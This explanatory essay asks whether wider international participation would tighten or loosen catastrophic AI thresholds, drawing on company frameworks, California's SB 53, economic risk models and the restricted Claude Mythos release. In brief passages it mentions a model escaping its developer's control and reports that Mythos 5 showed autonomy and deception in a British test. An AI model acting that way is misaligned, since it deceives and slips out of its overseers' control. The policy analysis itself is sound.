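# Would Broader International Participation Tighten or Loosen Catastrophic AI Thresholds?

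## What a catastrophic AI threshold is, and what tightening one would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known, and only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build such models. A general-purpose model is trained on a very broad body of data and can do unrelated tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Lawmakers want a definition they can measure, so California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Researchers more often define frontier AI by what a model might do. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities may pose severe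 risks to public safety.

A catastrophic AI threshold is a stated level of AI capability, or of expected harm, beyond which a developer must test further, add safeguards, halt or give up the system, because the damage could be catastrophic. For example, a model that can help with chemistry can also help someone make poison, and a model that works alone for long stretches may do things nobody wanted. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early guide for companies, describes a process in which developers set thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are missing.

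Most governments take no part in setting these thresholds. If they did, the thresholds might become stricter or laxer, depending largely on what "stricter" means.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, first defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks three model abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research itself.

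OpenAI defines two levels for each ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can run the whole process on laboratory equipment without a person. Staff test new models for signs of these levels. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

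The death toll determines which dangers deserve a threshold. Testers cannot measure deaths that have not happened, so they check whether a model has reached a specified capability level.

OpenAI's Critical level has been tested once in practice. In August 2026, the company paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached Critical for cyberattack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI chose to strengthen the safeguards for its release rather than abandon the model.

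A red line forbids a system or a use outright, so it would have left no such way through. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign that opened at the UN General Assembly with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman borrowed some of this language on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a scheme in which the AI labs would agree on the limits among themselves and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, which is closer to a series of rising thresholds than to a red line.

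### Who sets thresholds at the end of 2026

AI companies mostly set catastrophic thresholds themselves, and they keep changing them. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between February and July 2026. Ireri and colleagues report that an older version counted thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic, a definition much like OpenAI's. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, has no general figure. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives a benchmark only for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, namely events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

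Anthropic has changed its promise as well as its definition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers and countries to harmonise their rules. OpenAI's numbers may also change. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

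Legislators have set much lower thresholds. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. California's dollar figure is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold at 50 fatalities or $1 billion for legal purposes, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for what it regards as the most serious risks.

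California's SB 53 contains no capability threshold of its own, so the state is not many times stricter than the companies. Legislators left each large developer to write its own thresholds, and required it to publish them, follow them and explain any material change within 30 days. The law also requires a report with each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents.

New York has a frontier AI law too, the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice describes how companies should assess and reduce that risk. The US federal government controls releases informally, without a published threshold, so it is hard to say how strict its control is.

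### The four parts of stringency

The stringency of a threshold has four parts that can change separately: the level at which it is set, the harms it includes, the consequence it triggers, and its coverage, meaning whom it binds and who checks.

One way to tighten a threshold is to lower its level. Both leading American companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic's threshold looks a good deal lower, and the company has judged it met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic based that finding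 on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, but reaching it has milder consequences. If OpenAI reaches Critical, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan at its threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, tougher internal attacks on its safeguards, and a published risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. It does not include a halt, so anyone who compared only the levels would wrongly rank Anthropic's policy as the stricter one.

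Which harms count is a separate choice. OpenAI's legal framework, which has to satisfy the European code, includes harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. Harmful manipulation is not among the three abilities OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, nor is it on California's list. Adding a harm may change little in practice. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often be more useful than testing beforehand. The unit of measurement also matters. Ireri and colleagues would count an economic loss of five per cent of a country's GDP, which is a far smaller sum in Malawi than in the United States.

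A threshold that looks strict can have little effect if it covers few developers. California's main duties fall on developers that pass the computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, estimates that about five to eight companies qualify. Companies also largely do their own checking. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company in a pilot. This is better than no outside evaluation, but OpenAI could stop inviting the assessors.

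An agreement can tighten one part of a threshold while loosening another. Suppose a company must halt training when a model could plausibly help to kill 1,000 people. At an international conference, delegates from vulnerable countries get the figure lowered to 100. To win over reluctant governments, they agree that a developer who crosses the threshold need only notify a secretariat. The level is now ten times stricter, which is what a headline would mention, but there is almost no consequence for crossing it.

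California legislators lowered the casualty threshold in SB 53 but weakened the checks on developers, without any foreign government taking part. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured and required outside auditors, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. By the time of a later committee analysis, the figure had fallen to 50, where it stayed. The final law does not require audits; a developer must only describe how it approaches the use of third parties.

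### Non-frontier states and developing countries

Discussions of who is missing from AI governance tend to conflate non-frontier states with developing countries. A non-frontier state is one where no frontier AI is built, whether it is rich or poor. A developing country is one with low or middle income. Malawi is both. Norway is a non-frontier state but one of the richest countries in the world, while China is a frontier state that calls itself a developing country.

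India is the borderline case. It is a middle-income country whose companies and institutes train their own models, but those models are well behind the frontier. It counts here as a non-frontier state, though its government has a domestic industry to protect and hopes to catch up, so it may bargain more like a future builder of frontier models than like Malawi.

The two groups may want different things. Norway can pay for access to foreign models and for regulators who understand them. A poor country may share Norway's interest in avoiding an accident caused by someone else, but still fear that strict rules will keep useful technology out of its reach. A government may well want limits on building powerful AI without limits on spreading it, or the reverse.

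### Three ways of having a say

"Participation" covers at least three arrangements, and they need not push in the same direction.

The weakest form of participation is being heard. In July 2026, 170 countries took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led its strand on safe AI. Their joint account, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), argues that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. That would greatly tighten the rules on who checks systems. A hearing can't force any company to change its thresholds, but it can put a harm on the agenda that developers had overlooked.

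Signing is a stronger form of participation. A state puts its name to a text, which may or may not bind it. The option to refuse gives the state some leverage, because sponsors who want many signatories have a reason to soften the wording. But even if a hundred non-frontier states sign a strict text, it will not cover most frontier AI companies if the United States and China stay out.

Participation can also mean having a vote or a veto. Under majority voting, states that build no frontier AI could in principle outvote those that do, though the builders might then leave. A veto lets a single government block a text, so it favours an agreement no stricter than the least willing necessary party will accept. Most EU member states build no frontier AI, but they already have a vote and helped pass the AI Act, so the thresholds of 2026 were not set by frontier companies and their governments alone.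 Norway, which is outside the EU but inside its single market, adopts much EU market law without voting on it.

The comparison therefore needs a fixed starting point, and the cleanest is the set of thresholds that frontier companies and their own governments would choose alone. The question is what would change if non-frontier states, especially developing countries, gained a hearing, a signature or a vote. Their participation could lower or raise the thresholds, lengthen or shorten the list of harms, increase or reduce what crossing a threshold triggers, and bind more developers under closer checks or fewer under looser ones.

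## The argument that states exposed to AI risk without its profits want stricter limits

If a frontier AI system caused a global catastrophe, non-frontier states would share the harm, but they receive less of the gain from building powerful AI. Governments favour limits that fit their own country's balance of harm and gain, so non-frontier states should favour stricter limits than frontier companies and their governments would choose alone. This is the main reason to expect that non-frontier states would tighten catastrophic thresholds if they had a real say.

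The conclusion needs all three premises, and none of them is entirely safe.

### A model of the preferred limit

Let c be the level of AI capability that a threshold permits, so a higher c means a laxer limit. Suppose a state gains b from each unit of capability, for a total benefit of b·c. Each further unit is more dangerous than the last, so suppose the total harm is v·c²/2, where v is the state's vulnerability. One more unit of capability then adds b in benefit and v·c in harm. The state prefers the limit at which these are equal, c = b/v.

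For example, a frontier state with b = 8 and v = 1 prefers a limit of 8. A non-frontier state with a quarter of the benefit and twice the vulnerability (b = 2, v = 2) prefers a limit of 1. If the frontier state sets the limit alone, it ends up 32 units better off than with no AI at all, and the other state ends up 48 units worse off. Any compromise between the two would be tighter than the frontier state's preferred limit.

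Now suppose that people in the second state are so poor that each unit of benefit is worth five times as much to them. Its b rises from 2 to 10, and its preferred limit from 1 to 5. That is still stricter than the first state's limit of 8, but by much less. If each unit were worth more than eight times as much, the poorer state would want the laxer limit.

However, a lost dollar hurts a poor household more for the same reason that an extra dollar helps it more. If the catastrophe were purely economic, need would also multiply the harm by five, and the preferred limit would fall back to 1. Need loosens the limit only when poverty does not magnify the harm, and the most important such harm is death.

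These numbers are invented. Real values of b and v are hard to find, but there is evidence on which way they differ between countries.

### How exposed non-frontier states are

Human extinction would be equally bad for Malawi and the United States, but a smaller catastrophe that did the same dollar damage to each would be worse for Malawi, and a threshold in dollars doesn't account for this. Ireri and colleagues, who count a loss of five per cent of a country's GDP as severe, compare what a $200 billion disaster would do to Kenya and to the UK. Kenya would lose about 150 per cent of a year's output, has foreign reserves of $10 billion, and would probably need an international bailout lasting decades. The UK would lose about six per cent and could cover most of that from reserves and borrow the rest.

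Five per cent of GDP is about $180 billion for the UK, close to the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It is $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa. An AI disaster could destroy São Tomé's entire annual output of about $822 million and still fall short of California's $1 billion threshold.

Adopting the five per cent rule would therefore tighten the economic threshold by a factor of thousands for the smallest states. But Ireri and colleagues set a casualty threshold much closer to the companies' figure than to California's 50. After looking at recent massacres and political crises in Africa, they settled on thousands of deaths or grave injuries over a period of months, or hundreds within weeks. They also count a harm only if it would not have happened without frontier AI, whereas California requires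 only that the model materially contributed. Their definition is a proposal for people who design safety tests, and it suggests that researchers who put African risks first may still want a high threshold for catastrophe.

Vulnerability also depends on how well a country can cope once something has gone wrong, and for epidemics the evidence is fairly clear. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization (WHO) considers necessary for universal health coverage. Ireri and colleagues use malaria to show how much the capacity to cope matters. The WHO's eradication campaign, which began in 1955, used much the same methods everywhere. It helped to eliminate the disease in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak public health systems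 could not treat existing cases while the money went to spraying.

The evidence on cyberattacks is less direct. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works most or all of the time, and a failure in one weak system can spread to others, as when a power cut disrupts a hospital. But a clinic that keeps paper records has less for an attacker to shut down. That protection will shrink as poorer countries adopt AI. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

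A government cannot do much about this exposure at home. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that people can reach foreign AI software through virtual private networks even where the state blocks it, and that the data centres running it may be in another jurisdiction. They conclude that these countries should try to influence powerful AI while companies are still developing it, for example by forming coalitions to press the companies and Western governments.

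Their list of dangers is longer than any company's. Besides mass death from AI that pursues the wrong goals, it includes economic decline as automation removes the advantage of cheap labour, more destructive wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, and the subordination of local cultures. If states brought this whole list to a negotiation, they would widen the range of harms that thresholds cover, but they might not make the existing thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattack stricter.

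### How AI's gains are likely to be divided

Current estimates support the second premise, though the gap is smaller than one might expect. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, starts from an assumed boost to productivity and scales it for each region by how much of the region's work AI could affect and how ready the region is to use AI. About 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies involve a lot of work that AI can do or assist with, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries. The paper then puts these regional boosts into a model of world trade and investment.

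| Region | Extra output after ten years, optimistic case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Low-income countries are forecast to gain half as much as the United States in percentage terms, and far less in dollars. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more from generative AI in the short run, because they have more knowledge-based industries and are better prepared. The World Trade Organization projects that, if today's technological divides persist, incomes would rise by 2040 by 14 per cent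 in high-income countries, 11 per cent in middle-income countries and 8 per cent in low-income countries, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*.

The IMF figures probably understate the gap. They are calculated as if every country could get the chips and models it needs. *The Global Impact of AI* includes another scenario in which export restrictions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. The paper's economic model also has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out the profits that American shareholders earn from AI sales abroad.

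Still, every region in these forecasts gains. The EU and Switzerland, which mostly don't develop frontier AI, gain more than China. "Exposed to the risk without the profits" fits São Tomé but describes Norway poorly, because Norway can own shares in AI companies and has a workforce ready to use their products.

### Whether governments follow this balance

The third premise treats a country as if it were one person weighing costs and benefits. Abungu and colleagues list some harms that governments themselves may inflict, citing reports that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to watch journalists and activists. A ruler who wants better surveillance may see this use of AI as a benefit, even though citizens would see it as a harm.

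Governments may also put development first. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), which shares its lead author with the 2024 paper, argues that if developing countries come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their growth, they may support less demanding international rules so that AI develops faster. They might also relax their own data and labour laws to attract AI companies. The 2023 paper cites one report that already urged African countries to concentrate on adopting AI, since even a fraction of the growth expected from it would transform their economies.

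Climate negotiations show that a government can want strict limits for other countries and lenient ones for itself. At the 2015 Paris conference, India argued that rich countries should make ambitious cuts and that developing countries needed room to grow. The final agreement says that developed countries should adopt absolute targets for reducing emissions, but only encourages developing countries to move towards them. The question of whether India wanted a strict agreement therefore has no single answer.

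### Why poorer people might accept more risk

It could be rational for a poor country to want growth badly enough to accept AI risk for it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) formalizes this objection.

Suppose advanced AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g each year, but also has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves humanity an e^(−δT) chance of surviving. Jones looks for the T that maximizes expected utility, which is the chance of survival multiplied by how good life is for the survivors.

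The utility of consuming an amount x is u(x) = ū + x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log x when γ equals 1. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. The curvature γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility whether that person is rich or poor, and utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2 or more, utility approaches a maximum of ū, however much a person consumes.

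The answer depends on L, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so L is roughly 6. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as L is below g/δ. As people get richer, L rises because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. Eventually L reaches g/δ, and they should stop running the AI.

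If growth is 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. If γ is 1, L rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the acceptable total risk is 2 per cent. Doubling the yearly risk to 2 per cent lowers g/δ to 5, which is below the American L of 6, so society should not run the AI at all for any of these values of γ.

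A second version of the model treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. With γ at 2, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because longer life, unlike more money, does not lose its value as people get richer.

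Jones applies this to poor countries, concluding that people with very low consumption would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. The table uses the formula to show how much more willing, comparing an average American with someone who consumes half as much, with γ set to 2. Only the first row is Jones's own result; the rest put other values into the same formula. The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of people, so δ can also stand for a person's own yearly chance of being killed.

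| Person | Growth from AI | Yearly risk | Preferred years of use | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 10% | 1% | 4.5 | 4% |
| Half of American consumption | 10% | 1% | 11.5 | 11% |
| The same, with half the growth | 5% | 1% | 10.8 | 10% |
| The same, with a quarter of the growth | 2.5% | 1% | 0 | 0% |
| The same, with half the growth and twice the risk | 5% | 2% | 0 | 0% |

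These results weaken the simple version of the exposure argument. The person in the third row gets half the American's growth, roughly the proportion in the IMF estimates, yet accepts more than twice the risk. A smaller share of the gain is not enough to make this person stricter. Their growth would have to fall to about 3 per cent, less than a third of the American rate, before the two agreed on when to stop. In the last row, greater vulnerability produces the stricter preference. So the argument is weaker for extinction, which would threaten everyone equally, than for epidemics and other disasters that kill more people where hospitals are weak.

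The last row doesn't hold for everyone either. Someone with a quarter of American consumption, but the same 5 per cent growth and 2 per cent yearly risk, would want to run the AI for almost 14 years.

The formula should not be applied much further down the income scale. With γ at 2 and American values for the rest, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average has negative utility, which implies that they would be better off dead. People in the poorest countries, where living standards are about a fiftieth of American ones, would surely disagree. Setting γ to 1 avoids this problem, but in the case where an American should refuse to run the AI at all (growth of 10 per cent, yearly risk of 2 per cent), someone at a fiftieth of American consumption should accept a 44 per cent chance of extinction. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is not a sound basis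 for a treaty.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from life expectancy instead of consumption. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. On this view the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and some of them would die before a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that this does not cancel out their shorter life expectancy.

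The calculation covers only people who already exist, and Bostrom warns that it does not amount to a policy recommendation. It also leaves out the possibility that citizens of the country leading AI development will benefit more than others. That omission matters a great deal for a non-frontier state, which might well accept a serious risk in return for a share of the benefits, but not if the benefits went to other countries.

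### A catastrophe is permanent, and its victims did not choose it

A country may be able to make up later for growth it forgoes this year, but extinction is permanent, which is a reason to wait if waiting makes AI safer. Jones allows that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and only then apply the calculation. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of a pause and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, finds that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

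Delay also does permanent harm. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and a cure that arrives next year will not help them. This is a serious point, but it is weaker for poor countries. Malaria was the fourth largest cause of death in Africa in 2021, and many other regions had eliminated it decades earlier without AI. There are other ways to save those lives than reaching superintelligence sooner, and at least one of them is probably surer.

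Many people also feel that extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, because it prevents every later generation. Jones acknowledges that this view would lead to more cautious limits. In the model, however, giving more weight to the future does not always lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

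The objection about consent does not depend on these numbers. Jones imagines a single planner who takes the gamble for everyone. In reality, a few companies and governments take it, and people elsewhere bear much of the risk. Abungu and colleagues call mass deaths in the Global South "particularly unjust" when the technology was developed in the Global North and mainly benefits people there. Even if a Malawian farmer would be wise to accept a 10 per cent risk in return for a much better life, a company in San Francisco is not entitled to accept it for the farmer, let alone to keep most of the gains.

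This argument strongly supports giving non-frontier states a say, but it gives less reason to think they would use it to tighten the thresholds. A government that knowingly accepted the risk in exchange for growth would satisfy the objection as well as one that refused.

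## Limits on building AI and limits on spreading it

A government that fears an AI catastrophe but also wants growth can ask for strict limits on building AI and loose limits on spreading it. A development-side limit restricts the training, testing or first release of a powerful model, and mainly burdens frontier companies and their governments. A diffusion-side limit restricts who may obtain models, model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), chips or computing power, and mainly burdens users and importing countries. Malawi trains no frontier models, so a ban on training them would hurt it little at first, while a ban on exporting them could hurt it a lot.

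Extending the earlier model makes this more exact. The non-frontier state again has a benefit of b = 2 per unit of capability and a vulnerability of v = 2. If a, between 0 and 1, is the share of AI's usefulness that reaches users outside the frontier countries, the state's benefit becomes a·b·c, where c is the permitted capability. Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse AI, which adds a harm of m·a·c²/2, with m = 1. Full access (a = 1) then leaves the state better off than no access (a = 0) whenever c is below 2b/m, which is 4. With full access, the state's preferred limit on capability is b/(v + m), or about 0.7. The state therefore wants a low limit on what anyone builds and full access to everything under that limit.

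These two wishes support each other, because sharing is safer when the models are weaker. But if the frontier state gets its own preferred ceiling of 8, wider access adds more misuse than benefit for the non-frontier state, which should then want some limits on spreading too. Exclusion also lowers the non-frontier state's preferred ceiling. If only a quarter of AI's usefulness reaches it, that ceiling falls from about 0.7 to about 0.2, because it has less to lose when others stop building AI.

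### Who pays for five kinds of limit

A cap or pause on training reduces frontier companies' revenue and their governments' lead, but it protects everyone, including people who never use AI. Developing countries therefore seem to have reason to support one, depending on its design. A cap at a fixed capability level lets countries behind the frontier catch up to that level, while a rule that allows only a few licensed companies to do large training runs could keep everyone else behind permanently. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India's IT ministry is speeding up work on its own frontier models, so India would care about the difference.

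Mandatory testing before release costs developers money and causes some delay. It protects everyone if the testers look for the right harms, but governments that take part also learn early what is coming. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US agencies early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. A government without such an arrangement gets a safer model but no advance warning. Developing countries should therefore support mandatory testing and ask to see the results. They would have a reason to object if it also applied to small local developers who couldn't afford it.

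A ban on open-weight release above a capability level would protect people everywhere from misuse, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. The ban would hurt developers that give their weights away and anyone who needs a cheap model to adapt and run on their own machines. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as cost, availability and how much control they keep. African governments have good reason to resist a ban that starts at a low capability level, but less reason if it starts at a very high one.

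When a company releases a model only to vetted users, people without access are left less protected, because the vetted users can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. A developing country will want access and, if it can't get it, will probably object to the restriction itself, much as Pakistan warned at the UN in 2026 against gatekeeping.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados has called for buyers to have the right to shut an AI system off. This right takes some revenue and control from the seller. It protects the buyer's public, and almost any importer should want it because the importer decides when to use it. However, it does nothing about a dangerous model running in another country, and it is much less useful once the importer's banks and hospitals depend on the system.

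### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws unknown to the software's makers and work out how to exploit them. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. Anthropic decided not to sell the model openly and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its cyber models.

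This was a limit on spreading AI, because Anthropic kept building it. On June 9 it released a successor in two forms. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* were all American, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos at first. British banks got it at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists the 14 countries that the *Financial Times* named, which were India and 13 rich countries. None was in Africa or Latin America, though the list was incomplete.

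Anthropic's choice of partners partly explains this pattern. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but like a catastrophe threshold in dollars, it can overlook small countries. A payment system that serves everyone in a country of ten million people reaches only a tenth of that 100 million figure.

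Indian officials were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos and then asked for access to it. In April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in senior bankers and regulators to discuss the danger, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that the government opened talks with Washington and Anthropic to seek equitable access, so that India's critical infrastructure would not be at risk. Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, also asked Anthropic directly for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

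A small number of Indian organisations got Mythos Preview in June, but in early July India was still asking for access to the stronger Mythos 5. The US government had kept its restrictions on that model after an order that briefly cut off all foreigners. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the country could not wait. According to Gupta, the ministry was already testing critical code with other models, which Krishnan estimated were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos.

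The South African bank Capitec applied for the early access that JPMorgan already had, according to daily.dev's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that includes South Africa. That briefing could warn South African regulators, but banks' software would still need to be repaired.

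Elsewhere in Africa, the public evidence is more about weak defences than about Mythos itself. The financial publisher Serrari Group reported that central bankers from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Botswana and Tunisia acknowledged at a conference that much of the continent's banking sector was unprepared for modern attacks. The Congolese central bank's governor said it had not previously had a chief information security officer, according to the newsletter CybAfrique. Latin American governments seem to have said little in public about their exclusion.

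### How a safety measure can leave a country less safe

Whether the restriction harmed the excluded countries depends on what it is compared with. They were almost certainly safer than they would have been after an unrestricted release, which would have given criminals the model on the first day. They also benefited from other people's repairs. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and some of them maintain software that much of the world uses. If Amazon's cloud service repairs its own code, African banks that run on it are safer too. The commentator enamara makes this argument in *One company's conscience is not a governance framework* but warns that security inherited from foreign companies is fragile.

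A wider vetted release would have protected the excluded countries better. A foreign company that scans its own code will not find the flaws in software that a local bank or tax office wrote for itself. Repairs to shared software help only those who install them, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. Axios reported that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A large bank might install an urgent repair the same day, but a rural cooperative without security staff could take weeks. If attackers have similar tools, the publication of many new flaws could leave the cooperative less safe than before they were found.

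Anthropic also expected the restriction to give defenders only a short time. In June it predicted that within six to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Organisations with access could use those months to repair their systems. Those without access would face the same attackers later with more of their flaws unrepaired. Criminals who found the big banks well defended would also have a reason to try the small ones.

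In July 2024 an attack on one technology supplier disrupted payments at nearly 300 small institutions in India, though FinDev Gateway notes that nobody reported financial losses. The International Monetary Fund has warned that emerging economies are disproportionately exposed to such risks, according to Computer Weekly. This is an argument about how a country's exclusion from Glasswing could cause harm, but nobody seems to have traced an actual attack to such an exclusion.

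Access would not have solved the whole problem either. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write from Sweden, a rich non-frontier state that faces the same dependence. They point out that Mythos 5, the model Europe was anxious to obtain, showed alarming autonomy and deception in a British test in July. A foreign government can revoke access, and even secure access gives a country no say over how companies train their models or how fast they move. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to pool their resources and build frontier models together, though they accept that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first. It would give its members more control, but it would also add another frontier developer.

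### Cases that blur the distinction

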